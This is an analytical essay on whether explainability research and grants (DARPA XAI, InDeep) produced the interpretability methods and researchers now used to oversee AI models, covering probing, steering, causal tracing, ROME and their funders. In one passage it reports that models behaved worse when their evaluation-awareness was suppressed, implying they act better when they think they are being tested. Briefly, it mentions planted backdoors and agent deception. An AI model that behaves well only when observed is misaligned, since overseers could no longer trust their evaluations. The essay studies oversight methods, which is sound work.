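In 2018 Kim and colleagues used similar mathematics to explain a network's decisions in terms of concepts that people recognise. To test whether stripes matter when a network identifies zebras, a researcher collects the network's activations for striped images and for other images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept vector is the direction in which activations move from "not striped" to "striped". A gradient then shows how much the zebra score rises when the activations shift slightly in that direction.

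In steering, researchers make the shift and observe what the model does. In the three-unit example, adding half of the probe's weights to the activations changes them from 1, 0.4 and 0.2 to 2, −0.1 and 0.45. The probe's score rises from 1.7 to about 4.3. The rest of the model then runs on the altered activations. If the model's behaviour changes in the expected way, that is evidence that the direction helps produce that behaviour.

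Anthropic checked its emotion probes by adding an emotion's vector, and found that this shifted the model's preferences and behaviour in a direction consistent with that emotion.

Anthropic also studied test recognition by intervening on its models' internals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the system card's finding that inhibiting the model's representations of being evaluated led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but other tests showed limited effects. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Mythos Preview.

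The Opus 4.6 result may mean that the model behaves better when it detects a test, in which case ordinary evaluations make it look safer than it is. Or noticing that a request could be a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this in real use. Mowshowitz also reports that steering made the model talk less about being tested but seemed to have less effect on its unspoken awareness. If some of that awareness remained, the experiment may have underestimated how differently the model behaves without it.

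However the result is interpreted, Anthropic could not have run this test by reading transcripts. Steering is clearly used to oversee models. As for its origins, Barez and colleagues describe it as an extension of probing from observation to intervention. They discuss Kim and colleagues' concept vectors as a related technique, which is weaker evidence that concept vectors led to the steering used in audits, and the mathematics is so simple that several groups could have arrived at it separately.

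### Where sparse autoencoders came from

Autoencoder features figure prominently in Anthropic's audits, but they mostly didn't come from explainability research, so they support the spillover argument much less than they otherwise would.

Sparse autoencoders address the problem that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A leading explanation is that networks use overlapping combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the original network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

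Barez and colleagues trace this idea directly to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, including a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field. Sparse coding represents each signal with a few elements from a large set. Olshausen and Field applied it to natural images to help explain how the brain processes vision, not to explain an AI system to a user.

Explainability may still have contributed to how auditors choose which features to examine. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features an autoencoder finds may be illusory or have no effect on the model's behaviour. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, also from the notes on Mythos Preview, Anthropic used gradient attributions to identify which of its autoencoder's features were causally important. Marks and colleagues had combined autoencoders and gradients in a similar way on much smaller models.

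Anthropic's use of "gradient attributions" on a leading model is documented, and attribution was a central concern of explainability research. The term could refer to anything from a single gradient to integrated gradients, so the description suggests that Anthropic drew on attribution research in general but doesn't show which method it used.

### Causal mediation and causal tracing

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In 2020, Vig and colleagues used it to identify which components of language models were responsible for gender bias. They changed a model's input or internal states, measured the effect on its output, and found that a small number of attention heads were decisive.

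In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a language model stores facts. They describe their method, causal tracing, as an extension of earlier causal research that includes Vig and colleagues' paper. Causal tracing is activation patching with random noise in place of a second prompt. For example, the model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researcher adds noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", restores one saved activation at a time, and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

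Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in the fifteenth layer, at the last token (a word or word fragment) of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Most of the effect at that position came from feed-forward modules, which process each token separately, rather than from attention.

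Meng and colleagues tested this finding with a method they called ROME, which edits the weights in one of these modules. They inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL one at a time, and the edited model preferred the new answer in almost every case and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On related facts that should have stayed the same, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. The edits were therefore fairly precise, although Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool and not as a practical way to correct a model.

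The ROME paper also shows why a citation alone can't establish that one method grew out of another. Meng and colleagues cite integrated gradients, but only to report that causal tracing was more informative. By contrast, they credit Vig and colleagues with identifying "a natural case for causal mediation analysis". Nanda credited ROME when he developed attribution patching, so there is good documentation that current circuit research descends from Vig and colleagues' gender-bias study.

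Causal mediation has a less direct link to oversight. Vig and colleagues found components responsible for a harmful bias, which comes close to an audit, but they studied older language models for research purposes. Anthropic's experiments with evaluation awareness also change an internal state and measure the effect on behaviour. Causal mediation clearly helped to shape the research methods, but its influence on the audits themselves is inferred from this similarity and not proven.

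### Network Dissection

David Bau, who co-led the ROME paper, had earlier worked on *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), one of the best-known studies of individual units in vision networks. To measure how well single units match concepts that people can name, the team assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and bedrooms, mostly pixel by pixel.

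For each unit, the method marks the parts of the images that produce the strongest 0.5% of its activations. It then calculates a score by dividing the area where these parts overlap with a labelled concept by the total area they cover together. If the marked parts cover 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 150 and they share 50, the total area is 200 pixels and the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score over all the images exceeded 0.04.

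They also tested whether individual units matched concepts better than mixtures of units did. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network and mixed their outputs with a random rotation. A compensating change in the next layer could undo the rotation, so the network could still classify images equally well. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so training had made the original units more interpretable than an arbitrary mixture of them.

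The evidence suggests that ROME did not grow out of this research. Meng and colleagues do not cite *Network Dissection*, and they explain on the project's website that they took the editing technique from a 2020 paper by Bau and others on rewriting the rules inside an image generator. They also emphasise that ROME treats memory in terms of directions across many neurons rather than individual neurons.

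Barez and colleagues place *Network Dissection* among early attempts to interpret individual neurons, and report that later studies found many neurons with several unrelated meanings. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, but they gave each unit only its best-matching label, so their count would not reveal a second meaning. Their work may well have influenced how people thought about the insides of networks, but it does not qualify as a method for overseeing current models.

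### Methods that still need an example

Influence functions trace a model's behaviour to its training data by estimating, without retraining the model, how an output would change if a particular training example had been given slightly more or less weight. Koh and Liang applied this older statistical idea to modern machine learning in 2017.

Barez and colleagues do not count influence functions as mechanistic analysis, because these methods trace a behaviour to the training data without examining the computation in between. But Barez and colleagues also report that researchers increasingly combine the two approaches, using internal analysis to suggest where a behaviour came from and data attribution to check. The combination would suit the investigations Lindsey describes into the causes of misbehaviour, but that doesn't show that auditors use it. To support the spillover argument, there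 would need to be an audit in which influence functions contributed to the findings.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, until it has distributed the whole score over the input. Bereska and Gavves list it with integrated gradients among attribution methods. In 2025, Jafari and colleagues, including Nanda, adapted relevance propagation to find circuits. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation. Like EAP-IG, relevance patching has no documented use in an audit yet.

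Saliency maps, which make up a large part of explainability research, highlight the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some of these methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. If someone replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and the map hardly changes, the map can't be describing what the network learned. It may still look convincing, because a highlighted outline of a dog makes sense to a person whether or not the network used it.

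Barez and colleagues also note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some change their explanations when the input is altered in ways that don't affect the model. Gradients can still be useful despite these failures, because researchers can check an attribution inside a model with a real patch. The gradient calculation has therefore proved more useful for oversight than the maps that first made it popular.

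LIME and SHAP are among the best-known methods for explaining a model's individual decisions. LIME, the 2016 method that DARPA's call cited as promising, runs the model on many slightly altered versions of one input and fits a simpler model to the results. SHAP scores each feature of the input by the average change in the output when that feature is added to different combinations of the others. Both can help a loan applicant see which facts counted against them.

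Overseers could use LIME and SHAP too. Barez and colleagues think that input attribution in general helps with debugging, initial audits and deciding what to investigate, but that it is insufficient for understanding a model's internal computation. They recommend these uses but don't describe an audit of an advanced model that relied on either method. Without such an example, LIME and SHAP don't count as methods now used to oversee AI models.

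This is a problem for the spillover argument, because these methods are the best suited to explaining decisions to users. The methods with the clearest role in oversight examine a model's internals, and their inventors often weren't trying to explain decisions to users.

### How much the internal methods can do

A spillover, however well documented, matters only as much as the method it helped. According to Barez and colleagues, many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but this assumption is largely untested.

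They do see tasks for which behavioural tests can't substitute. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is absent. Internal analysis might eventually settle such questions, and it might also reveal intentions that a model's outputs conceal. Current methods fall short of this in several ways:

- **They give incomplete explanations.** Causal tracing might identify a module that retrieves a fact about Paris and miss others that contribute to the same answer.
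- **They explain short outputs.** Most methods for finding circuits account for the choice of a single token. An agent that breaks into a computer system may produce many thousands of tokens, and researchers still struggle to trace behaviour over that length.
- **They don't guarantee control.** Disabling a component may achieve little if others compensate for it, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on the next.

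Limited access also restricts the use of these methods. Someone who can only send prompts to a model and read the replies can't record or change its activations. Outside auditors therefore depend on developers for the access they need to use methods that might uncover what behavioural tests miss.

The table sets out how each method fares.

| Method | Origin | Oversight use | Strength of the link |
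|---|---|---|---|
| Probing classifiers | Research on what language networks learn, from about 2015 | Emotion probes on Claude Mythos Preview; detecting a planted backdoor | Strong, though early work seldom aimed to help users |
| Steering | Extension of probing | Checking emotion probes; testing the effects of evaluation awareness | Strong |
| Concept vectors | Explaining decisions through familiar concepts, 2018 | Through steering, if at all | Moderate: similar mathematics, uncertain descent |
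| Gradient attribution | Explainability and other gradient research | Selecting important autoencoder features in Claude Mythos Preview | Moderate: clear use, exact source unknown |
| Causal mediation and causal tracing | Statistics, then a study of gender bias in language models | Mainly research on how models work | Moderate: clear descent, indirect use |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse coding and dictionary learning | Monitoring training and examining cover-ups | Strong use, but not an explainability method by descent |
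| Influence functions | Statistics, then machine learning in 2017 | Research on where behaviours come from | Unproven |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Attribution to inputs | Research on finding circuits | Unproven: clear descent, no audit |
| Network Dissection | Study of units in vision networks, 2017 | None established | Weak |
| Saliency maps | Explaining predictions by highlighting inputs | Suggested for debugging and initial audits | Weak: some methods failed basic tests |
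| LIME and SHAP | Explaining individual predictions | Suggested for debugging and initial audits | Weak: no audit established |

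## Who paid for the methods that carried over?

The spillover argument is about grants, so a method that came from explainability research and helps people oversee AI models supports it only if an explainability grant helped pay for that method. The most direct evidence is in the papers that introduced the methods, which list the researchers' employers and usually their funders. Many also give award numbers, which show whether DARPA money came from its explainability programme (XAI) or from one of its many other programmes.

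### Integrated gradients came from Google

All three inventors of integrated gradients worked at Google when they published it. Sundararajan and colleagues thank ten people for feedback and for finding bugs but don't mention a grant.

Attribution patching also began in a company, Anthropic, where Nanda started the project. He gives much of the credit to four colleagues there and finished the write-up in his own time. In the standard example of a spillover, integrated gradients led to attribution patching, so both methods began at private companies. Even if Nanda had copied his formula from the 2017 paper, this would only show that Google's research had helped Anthropic's.

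EAP-IG, the circuit-finding method that does use integrated gradients, has the same problem. It took integrated gradients from explainability research, but Google's staff developed that technique.

Public money could still have contributed by funding earlier work. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to combine a strength of plain gradients with a strength of two earlier attribution methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. They also credit the developers of those two methods with recognising that attributions should add up to the change in the output. If, for instance, a German public grant for explainability paid for relevance propagation, that grant would deserve some credit for integrated gradients and a little for EAP-IG.

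It would be hard to say how much Sundararajan and colleagues drew on relevance propagation, because they also relied on cost-sharing theory from economics and argue that relevance propagation violates one of their two basic axioms. Relevance propagation itself has no documented use in an audit, so for now a grant that funded it could support the spillover argument only through methods that built on it.

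### One DARPA contract behind three papers

The best evidence of explainability funding comes from David Bau's research on the internals of neural networks, much of it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

In the first *Network Dissection* paper, from April 2017, Bau and colleagues thank the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Office of Naval Research, MIT and several companies, but not DARPA XAI. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), has a similar list but adds DARPA XAI contract FA8750-18-C-0004 at the top. The method already existed by then, so DARPA's explainability money probably helped extend it rather than invent it.

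The same contract helped pay for a later paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), in which Bau and his co-authors went beyond matching units to concepts and tested what the units did. They switched off the 20 units most closely associated with trees in a network that generates pictures of churches. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% across 10,000 generated images. The pictures still looked realistic, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

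They then activated 20 "door" units at different places in the pictures. This readily added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, so the units' effect on what the network drew depended on the surrounding scene.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to oversight. The researchers altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network label it a bedroom. The units that detected snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were the ones already identified as important to the correct label or the false one. An overseer would want to diagnose faults this way, although this network only classified scenes.

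The ROME paper, which introduced causal tracing, reports that the same XAI contract supported its co-lead authors, Kevin Meng and Bau. A second DARPA contract also supported them both, but it came from SAIL-ON, a programme on AI systems that encounter unfamiliar situations, not on explainability.

In the published version of the ROME paper, Meng, Bau and Yonatan Belinkov also acknowledge an "AI Alignment grant" from Open Philanthropy. An earlier preprint names both DARPA contracts but not this grant. The grant may have arrived after much of the work was done, or the preprint may have left it out. Either way, a funder with an explicit safety purpose also supported ROME, so the work can't be credited to DARPA XAI alone.

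### Funders with other purposes

Causal tracing extends the causal mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues used to study gender bias in language models. Their paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), lists no explainability grant. It acknowledges a Siebel Fellowship for one author and support for another from Harvard's Mind, Brain, and Behavior Initiative. Jesse Vig did his part of the work at the Palo Alto Research Center, a corporate laboratory. Explainability funding therefore helped pay for adapting this idea to factual recall, but apparently not for its first use on language models.

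DARPA helped pay for LIME, one of the best-known explainability methods, but it did so before its XAI programme began and through a programme on another subject. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin thank the Office of Naval Research and TerraSwarm, a research centre in a semiconductor programme that DARPA co-sponsored. DARPA's name alone is therefore not enough to show that explainability funding paid for a method.

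This would matter more if people used LIME to oversee advanced models. In the paper's one experiment resembling oversight, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Even if this small test counted as oversight, the funding came from outside DARPA's explainability programme.

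Influence functions may be closer to a spillover from safety funding into explainability. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) acknowledges a Future of Life Research Award and a Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship. The award's name suggests that it came from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, including advanced AI. If the award was for AI safety, a safety funder helped pay for a method that explainability researchers now use.

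The table lists the funders of each method. "In part" means that an explainability programme was one of several funders.

| Paper | Authors' employers | Named funders | Explainability programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Google | None | No |
| Network Dissection, first version | MIT | NSF; Office of Naval Research (Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship); MIT; Toyota; Google; Amazon; NVIDIA; Facebook | No |
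| Network Dissection, longer version | MIT | The same funders, with a second NSF grant, plus DARPA XAI | In part |
| Individual units | MIT and other institutions | DARPA XAI; MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab; two NSF grants; Spanish science ministry; a Hong Kong early-career scheme; NVIDIA | In part |
| Causal mediation analysis | Salesforce, Harvard, Technion, Tel Aviv University | Siebel Fellowship; Harvard Mind, Brain, and Behavior Initiative | No |
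| ROME | MIT, Northeastern, Technion | DARPA XAI; DARPA SAIL-ON; Open Philanthropy; Israel Science Foundation; Azrieli Foundation | In part |
| LIME | University of Washington | Office of Naval Research; TerraSwarm (sponsors included DARPA) | No |
| Influence functions | Stanford University | Future of Life Research Award; Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship | No |
| Attribution patching | Anthropic, then Nanda's own time | No explainability grant | No |

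### Do DARPA's results meet both conditions?

DARPA's own assessment came too early to cover the most promising spillover. Gunning and colleagues submitted their retrospective on the XAI programme's successes, failures and lessons in November 2021, as the programme was ending. The ROME paper appeared in 2022, and Nanda began working on attribution patching in February and March of that year.

The programme was meant to help users, so its successes and failures are also an unreliable guide to its spillovers. A technique that no user found helpful might later be useful for oversight.

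A better test is whether the papers that DARPA XAI helped fund meet the two conditions for a carried-over method, documented descent and reported use in oversight.

On the available evidence, *Network Dissection* does not meet either condition. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* has a stronger case because it describes switching units on and off to see what changed, much as researchers now do when they steer language models. But this similarity doesn't show that steering developed from that work, and steering is usually traced back to probing. The same is true of the work by Charles River Analytics, the DARPA-funded team that added and removed concepts inside a network.

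ROME clearly meets the descent condition, since Nanda credits it as an inspiration for attribution patching. It falls short on oversight, because researchers use causal tracing and the methods derived from it mainly to study how models work, and no published audit of an advanced model is known to depend on them.

So none of these DARPA-funded papers fully meets both conditions. ROME comes closest, and it would qualify if the test were loosened to accept research tools likely to help future audits.

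Probing has the opposite problem. Its use in oversight is clear, since Anthropic has used probes to assess a model before release, but it has no single founding paper whose funders we could look up. Meng and colleagues cite three papers from 2017 and 2018 as examples of early probing, and others came before them. If an explainability grant paid for one of the influential early papers, probing is a strong case for the spillover argument. Without evidence of such a grant, probing shows only that a method carried over, not that explainability funding helped produce it.

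### What acknowledgements leave out

Acknowledgements are good evidence that a funder contributed to a piece of work, but much worse evidence of how much it contributed or to which part.

Most lists of funders don't give each funder's share. An equal split would assign DARPA XAI about 14% of the paper on individual units, which names seven sources of support, and 20% of the ROME paper, which names five. These percentages mean very little, because an equal split counts a gift of computer hardware the same as several years of a researcher's salary. The ROME paper is more informative than most because it lists which authors each source supported, but Meng and colleagues still thank three people together for "insightful discussions, financial support, and encouragement" without saying who provided the money.

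The funders a paper lists can also depend on the version. Someone who checked only the first *Network Dissection* paper would conclude that DARPA XAI had nothing to do with this line of research, while someone who checked only the longer version might think it had funded the method from the start. Comparing the two gives a more accurate answer, but many papers have only one version.

A programme's label doesn't always describe the work it funded. Meng and colleagues studied where a language model stores facts, a question fairly far from XAI's goal, which Gunning and Aha describe as helping end users. Researchers are often free to pursue questions that interest them, and a contract may support a student whose best idea has little to do with the original proposal. This freedom makes unexpected benefits more likely, but it also makes them harder to credit to the focus on explainability, because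 a general grant to the same laboratory might have produced the same paper.

A grant's title can also obscure its relevance to explainability. One of the NSF grants behind *Network Dissection* was called "Advancing Visual Recognition with Feature Visualizations". The title emphasises better recognition, but visualising a network's features is a standard way to make the network easier to understand. If this grant counts as explainability funding, then such funding supported *Network Dissection* from the beginning. That would strengthen the evidence that explainability funding paid for the method, though the method still has no established role in oversight.

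In company papers, a salary from Google or Anthropic doesn't appear as a grant, and neither does the public money that may have paid for an employee's earlier training. Companies also benefit from informal help. Sundararajan and colleagues thank Scott Lundberg, who helped develop SHAP, for feedback on integrated gradients, and the inventors of LIME thank him too. A list of funders doesn't show how much such conversations mattered or who paid for the time.

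Companies also supported university work, giving money, equipment or fellowships to the researchers behind *Network Dissection* and influence functions. So a paper's origin in a company or a university doesn't show whether public money supported it. But the spillover argument depends on a contribution from explainability grants in particular, not just from public science funding in general, and there is no direct evidence that such grants contributed to integrated gradients.

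### A better example

Integrated gradients was not the source of attribution patching, although the two are the standard example of a spillover from explainability to AI safety. No explainability grant is known to have paid for either method. EAP-IG does derive from integrated gradients, but it does not show that explainability funding paid for the spillover.

ROME is the strongest replacement for integrated gradients, and it does give explainability funding a documented connection to attribution patching. DARPA's XAI contract supported the ROME paper's two lead authors, and that paper is where Nanda first encountered the technique that attribution patching approximates.

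DARPA XAI helped pay for ROME, but so did other funders, including one that was paying for AI alignment, and Vig and colleagues had already applied causal mediation to language models without a named explainability grant. The example also rests on a single contract in a programme that funded eleven teams to build models and interfaces. It shows that an explainability grant can help to produce methods for studying the internals of language models, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. The case for ROME as an oversight method would be much stronger if an auditor used causal tracing, or a technique based on it, to find a fault in a model that people use.

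## Did explainability funding train the people who now study AI models for oversight?

A project that never produced a useful method could still have trained someone who later did important work on oversight. Defenders of the spillover argument could make three claims about training, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Researchers supported by explainability grants moved into interpretability for oversight, which is the study of a model's internals in order to oversee advanced AI. Showing this takes a record of who paid for their training and evidence of what they work on now.
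2. Those researchers supervised students who went into such work, even if the students never received explainability money themselves. This also requires the students' later careers, and some reason to think the supervisor made a difference.
3. Skills from explainability research made the move quicker. This requires a comparison with people who moved without those skills.

Public biographies, theses and laboratory pages can provide much of the evidence needed to test the claim about moving, but they provide less evidence about supervision and very little about speed.

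### David Bau

Bau, who co-led the ROME paper, is the clearest American example. He started his doctorate at MIT in 2015, after about twenty years as a software engineer at Microsoft, Google and elsewhere. He lists an MIT fellowship from the same year.

Bau had chosen his subject before DARPA's explainability programme, XAI, funded his work. *Network Dissection*, which he and his colleagues released in April 2017, does not acknowledge XAI. When it came out, Bau wrote on his website that engineers were building opaque systems into everyday life without knowing how they worked. He saw opening the "black box" as his part of that problem.

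DARPA's explainability programme, XAI, later paid for part of Bau's training, but it didn't draw him into the field. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) thanks six government and industry partners for collaboration and money. He lists DARPA XAI first, followed by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, Adobe, Facebook and Philips Signify. He also spoke at a meeting of the XAI programme's lead researchers in February 2019.

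After a year at Harvard, Bau set up a lab at Northeastern University to study the internals of language models and other neural networks. The lab also leads the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), for which Bau reports $9 million in NSF funding. NDIF lets researchers remotely read and change the activations of large open models without needing the hardware to run them.

Bau now spends part of his time on interpretability for oversight. His recent publications include a 2024 paper arguing that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits and a 2025 report on auditing bias in DeepSeek, and NDIF is running a lie-detection contest for AI with Cadenza Labs. But his laboratory also works a lot on image generators, and Bau presents its main aim as answering a fundamental research question.

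Bau's thesis is also some evidence that his earlier skills sped up the move. Its last experiments treat a layer of an image generator as a memory that stores associations, and change one association by editing the layer's weights. ROME, which appeared the year after he finished the thesis, applied the same idea to facts in a language model. He could reuse an approach he already had, although nobody can know how long he would have taken without it.

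### His students and colleagues

Bau lists eleven doctoral students and seven current, former or incoming postdoctoral researchers. One of the former postdocs, Sam Marks, led the work on sparse feature circuits and is now at Anthropic. Another, Aaron Mueller, is a professor at Boston University.

These careers only weakly support the claim about supervision. Bau became a professor in 2022, after the XAI programme ended, so the programme probably didn't pay for much of the training of the researchers he supervised. Its contribution would have come through Bau himself, whom several other funders also supported. Marks was already a trained researcher when he arrived as a postdoc, and might have gone into the same work if he had joined another laboratory.

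Kevin Meng, who co-led ROME as an undergraduate, received support from the XAI contract. By 2023 he had co-founded a company to build a database, but he still listed research posts at MIT and Northeastern. That was too early in his career to say whether he had stayed in the field or left it.

Sarah Schwettmann came from the same part of MIT. She worked with Bau's supervisor, Antonio Torralba, and has written several papers with Bau. She is now chief scientist of Transluce, an AI research organisation she co-founded, and her MATS profile lists her focus as interpretability and monitoring. But the support named in her biography is the NSF fellowship she held during her doctorate. An explainability grant may have paid for equipment or colleagues around her.

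### Gabriele Sarti and a Dutch explainability grant

The best-documented case of an explainability grant training someone for oversight comes from the Netherlands, in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for handling text and speech.

InDeep, a consortium of Dutch universities, received about €2 million from the Dutch research council for a project running from mid-2021 to mid-2026. The University of Groningen's 2020 notice of the award lists the amount as €1.9 million. The project's aims were close to DARPA's. Researchers would work with companies to find out which interpretability techniques gave users meaningful feedback, for example when searching legal and medical documents. They would also look for ways to let users correct a system, such as a speech recogniser that makes mistakes with an unfamiliar accent.

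The grant paid for training. *PhD position in Analysis and control techniques for spoken language applications* (Chrupała, 2022) advertised a fully funded doctoral post within InDeep.

Gabriele Sarti was one of InDeep's doctoral students. As he explains in *From Insights to Impact*, his thesis aimed to make translation systems more transparent and useful for professional translators. In 2026 he joined Bau's laboratory to work on NDIF, according to his Khoury College profile. He now wants to detect collusion and deception by AI agents. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, he describes combining fast attribution methods with tests that change something in the agent's situation and observe what happens.

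Sarti's case meets the conditions for a move well. He trained on a public grant with user-facing aims and now works on auditing AI agents. He also plans to rely on feature attribution, a standard method in explainability research, because it scales well to the long records that agents produce. His account calls for some caution, because he was answering a question about why he cares about existential safety, which would encourage anyone to emphasise that side of their work.

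His fellow students are a useful check, because they weren't selected for what they did afterwards. InDeep's *PhD Students* lists seven people, including Sarti. One of the others studies information extraction for disaster relief, another measures how hard pieces of music are to play on the guitar, and a third studies how systems analyse arguments. InDeep records that Sarti was the first to finish, in December 2025. Mohebbi and Kamp still describe themselves as doctoral candidates. So far one of the seven has made the move, and that number could rise as the others graduate.

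### Other researchers from language processing

By 2017, Yonatan Belinkov, a co-author of ROME, was studying what translation models learn about grammar. He later helped found BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, and is now at the Technion in Israel. In his January 2026 advertisement on the networking site b2match, *Postdoc in AI interpretability, safety, control*, he sought applicants to work on AI safety as well as interpretability. He has moved towards safety, but none of this shows that an explainability grant paid for his doctorate.

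Fazl Barez, first author on *Understanding AI from the Inside*, did his doctorate at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics under Shay Cohen, with Bau on his committee. He now leads a laboratory that, according to his University of Oxford profile, tries to turn interpretability research into practical oversight. The spillover argument depends on explainability funding having trained people for exactly this kind of work, but it is also unknown who funded Barez's training.

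Lukas Galke studied how networks represent information, then spent time at an institute for the psychology of language. According to the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab's *Team* page, he now leads a project on mechanistic interpretability for safe language-model agents, with support from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. That support doesn't establish who paid for his earlier training.

Explainability grants are still creating jobs in this area. *Postdoc in Mechanistic Understanding of AI Reasoning at University of Copenhagen* (Augenstein, 2026) advertises a post under a European Research Council grant for explainability research. The postdoc will use mechanistic interpretability to study how language models acquire and reason over changing knowledge. These skills could be useful for oversight, but the advertised work is mainly about understanding how models reason.

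### People who came another way

Researchers don't need explainability training to do this kind of work. Stefan Heimersheim did a doctorate in astronomy at Cambridge, then worked on interpretability at Apollo Research, including how to use it to detect deception in language models, according to his profile at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. He is now at Google DeepMind. Szablewski joined LASR Labs, which trains and employs safety researchers, soon after a computer science degree, and is interested in how mechanistic interpretability can help with safety.

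Some people with a strong background in explainability went into other work. Srinivas did a doctorate in Switzerland and a postdoc at Harvard with Hima Lakkaraju, a well-known explainability researcher. He now works on computer vision for self-driving cars at Bosch, though he remains interested in interpretability.

| Researcher | Training | Did an explainability grant pay for it? | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
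| David Bau | Doctorate, MIT | In part (DARPA XAI) | Model internals, including audits |
| Gabriele Sarti | Doctorate, Groningen | Yes (InDeep) | Auditing AI agents |
| Kevin Meng | Undergraduate research, MIT | In part (DARPA XAI) | Database company and research posts in 2023 |
| Sarah Schwettmann | Doctorate, MIT | None known; NSF fellowship | Interpretability and monitoring at Transluce |
| Sam Marks | Postdoc, Bau's laboratory | Unknown | Anthropic |
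| Yonatan Belinkov | Doctorate, MIT | Unknown | Interpretability, safety and control |
| Fazl Barez | Doctorate, Edinburgh | Unknown | Interpretability for oversight |
| Lukas Galke | Doctorate, Kiel | Unknown | Interpretability for safe agents |
| Suraj Srinivas | Doctorate, EPFL; postdoc, Harvard | Unknown | Computer vision for self-driving cars |
| Stefan Heimersheim | Doctorate in astronomy, Cambridge | No | Interpretability, including detecting deception |
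| Andrzej Szablewski | Computer science degree, Cambridge | None known | Interpretability for safety |

Of the eleven people in the table, only Bau and Sarti have both documented explainability funding and a clear move towards oversight. Eleven careers are too few to estimate how often funded researchers make that move, and the table may miss people who left research for good, since they are less likely to keep a web page about their work.

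### How two communities came to study the same models

*Mechanistic?*, a history by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), suggests why so many researchers moved in the same direction, which individual careers don't explain. It divides researchers into an NLP interpretability community and a mechanistic interpretability community, which differ more in who belongs to them than in their methods.

The NLP community came first, publishing analyses of how networks handle language by 2016. It held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and its main conference added a track for interpretability and analysis in 2020. Its researchers studied attention, individual neurons and the information that probes could recover, all of which are still common subjects.

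Machine learning research at the time focused much more on images than on language. Saphra had found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. In image research, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, and researchers were increasingly sceptical of them.

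Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods. It first appeared publicly in a series of articles that he and others at OpenAI began in March 2020. The name therefore started as a way to mark a break with one of explainability's most popular techniques. (The break didn't last, since attribution patching and its successors brought gradients back.)

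Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 the work shifted from images to language. Circuit analysis had been new in computer vision, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, its application to language directly continued what the NLP community was already doing.

But most of the newcomers came from outside that community. Many came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they believed that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Since 2021, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) has been an important way into the field for people without a machine-learning background. This is evidence that the field didn't depend on explainability grants for its recruits.

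The two groups also read different things. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the wider AI alignment community opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the mechanistic community was growing.

When mechanistic researchers began to publish papers at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the papers reinvented or rediscovered known methods. Belinkov said that one prominent paper had failed to engage with about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. Activation patching is one method whose history got lost. Nanda credited it to the ROME paper, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

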